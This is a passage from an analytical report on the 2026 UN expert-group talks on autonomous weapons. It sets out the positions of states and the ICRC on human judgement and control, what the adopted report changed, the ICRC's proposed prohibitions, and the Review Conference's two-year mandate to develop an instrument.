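Israel wanted the sentence to require only that the use of the weapon comply with the law. Its delegate said the law does not require a human determination and the paragraph should focus on the legal outcome rather than the process. This is much the same position as Jensen's and faces the same difficulty with Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I, which requires planners to weigh the expected harm before launch. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but customary law contains a similar rule.

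Norway and Pakistan objected that the sentence demanded too little. Norway read it as suggesting that a determination before activation is always enough, and argued that the duty of constant care may require people to reassess the attack when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, as a standard of conduct, from capacity, as the ability to act. Pakistan feared that a state could make its determination in good faith and have no further obligation under the paragraph, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

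Both delegations favoured language based on an Irish proposal, under which people would keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement while the system operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that a person would not need constant control, only the ability to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law required that judgement. This answers Singapore's point about air defence but does not settle the disagreement about radar munitions, because states differ on whether the law requires a fresh judgement once the munitions are in the air.

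The ICRC took a position that several of these governments could accept. It said that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. It regarded the chair's list of measures as a minimum that states should not treat as optional. Israel, South Korea and the United States saw the measures as tools that might or might not be useful in a given case. The chair avoided both "must" and "may" in the wording.

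### The report of 4 September 2026

The chair suspended the meeting on the evening of 4 September and stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that allows talks to finish after their deadline. The group then adopted its report by consensus. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, separately from the drafts of July and 3 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls the final text "significantly watered down" and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States.

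| Subject | Before the final session | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" is needed | Kept, with the order reversed to "control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of armed conflict | Narrowed to the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | People should have due regard for them | Deleted |
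| Design and development | States must take the text's measures into account in both | References deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Requirements in the July 2026 draft | References deleted |
| Legal reviews of weapons | States "should" conduct them (December draft) | States "must" conduct them, which Türkiye reads as covering only each state's existing obligations |

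The evidence on the other December clauses is less direct. During the final week, the chair's text still included an assessment of legal and ethical considerations under the chain of command, which Israel wanted to remove. The text also still limited the types of targets, the duration and the area, but it no longer mentioned the number of engagements. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for that limit to be restored. Omitting it would hardly matter for the radar munitions, since each can strike only once, but it would matter for a gun with a large magazine. Norway wanted such a gun to stop after a set number of engagements until somebody reauthorised it.

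On 3 September, the day before adoption, Armenia welcomed that the new draft had kept safeguards on bias, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. A week later the chair told states that the adopted report contained measures for exercising control and human judgement and "a broad range of risk mitigation measures", according to the United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentioned automation bias or the human assessment of legal obligations by name, so their accounts do not show how much of the December wording on either subject survived.

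In the 3 September draft, the chair also deleted a paragraph because of a dispute over its verb. In the December text, the paragraph provided that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. The chair explained that "shall" was unacceptable to some delegations because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

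The chair also recorded the group's understanding that its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. Another United Nations transcript records his explanation that the description still covers a system that chooses targets within a class. He distinguished such a class from a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The radar munitions therefore count, because the commander has chosen a type of radar and the munitions find the individual ones. A missile that she sends against a column of vehicles that her staff have already located might not count.

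The report is not a treaty, as France reminded the other delegations, so its "must" clauses cannot create obligations by themselves. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that "must" reflected only obligations that each state already had, and that it did not accept these clauses as settled customary law. It also said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase.

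Türkiye's statement cannot change what the law requires of other states, but it makes the report harder to cite as evidence that governments believe a human determination is legally required. The ICRC also denies that control over a weapon's effects is a new standard, because it derives that requirement from existing rules. Türkiye and the ICRC can therefore both accept the sentence on control and human judgement while disagreeing about whether existing law requires what the ICRC says it does.

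### What the ICRC would add

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for prohibitions and restrictions that go beyond existing law.

Its most important addition would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The addition would prohibit the weapon in the valley even if the commander knew that every person there was an enemy soldier. It would still allow the radar munitions because the radar triggers the strike, although the strike may kill the people operating the radar.

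The ICRC gives three reasons. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify the weapons.

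Heller argues that software may one day recognise soldiers better than human soldiers do. If that is right, the point about combat would be weaker, and the ban would also lead to the additional civilian deaths that Jensen objects to. The concern about the weapons spreading would remain, because a weapon that reliably finds people is at least as useful to a criminal gang as one that makes mistakes.

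The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The December draft recommended restricting them to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier version of this rule, but the July draft dropped that recommendation. Under the restriction, a commander could not send an autonomous weapon to find and attack hotels or buses that soldiers are using. She could still attack them with a weapon whose target a person selects, if the attack was lawful. If the enemy jammed every radio link, she might not be able to attack them at all.

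The ICRC also wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The July draft moved towards this by requiring the weapons' functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and the ICRC listed that requirement among the parts that states must keep. The final report omits it. The prohibition on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, which the ICRC also considered essential, partly overlaps with the omitted requirement. But it gives engineers less guidance, because it applies to the effects of an attack and does not specify how the weapon must function.

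### Two more years

Support for a treaty grew quickly while the experts were negotiating. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters, 70 of them members of the convention. Those 70 are about 55% of the convention's membership, which the chair put at 128.

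The wider United Nations membership went further. In October 2026, 163 states used a resolution of the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, to call for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The committee's 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, had asked the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation". Neither resolution could force the convention's members to open negotiations, because they make such decisions by consensus and any one of them can block agreement.

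At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding agreement attached to the convention. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the negotiators to finish a protocol within a year.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it. He also thought autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian benefits. China supported developing rules within the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Britain wanted a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the September consensus. Neither China nor Britain called for or opposed a binding treaty in its statement.

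The Review Conference, which ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to a Swiss broadcaster's report cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop".

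The new mandate still goes further than the old one. The group's earlier task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to turn those elements into an instrument and address its legal nature. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

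The September report gives the experts a text to start from, but the governments that weakened it can block any later proposal. Even if the group recommends a protocol and the convention's members adopt it, the protocol will bind only the states that accept it. A majority of states could instead write a stricter treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, though China, Russia and the United States never joined that treaty.
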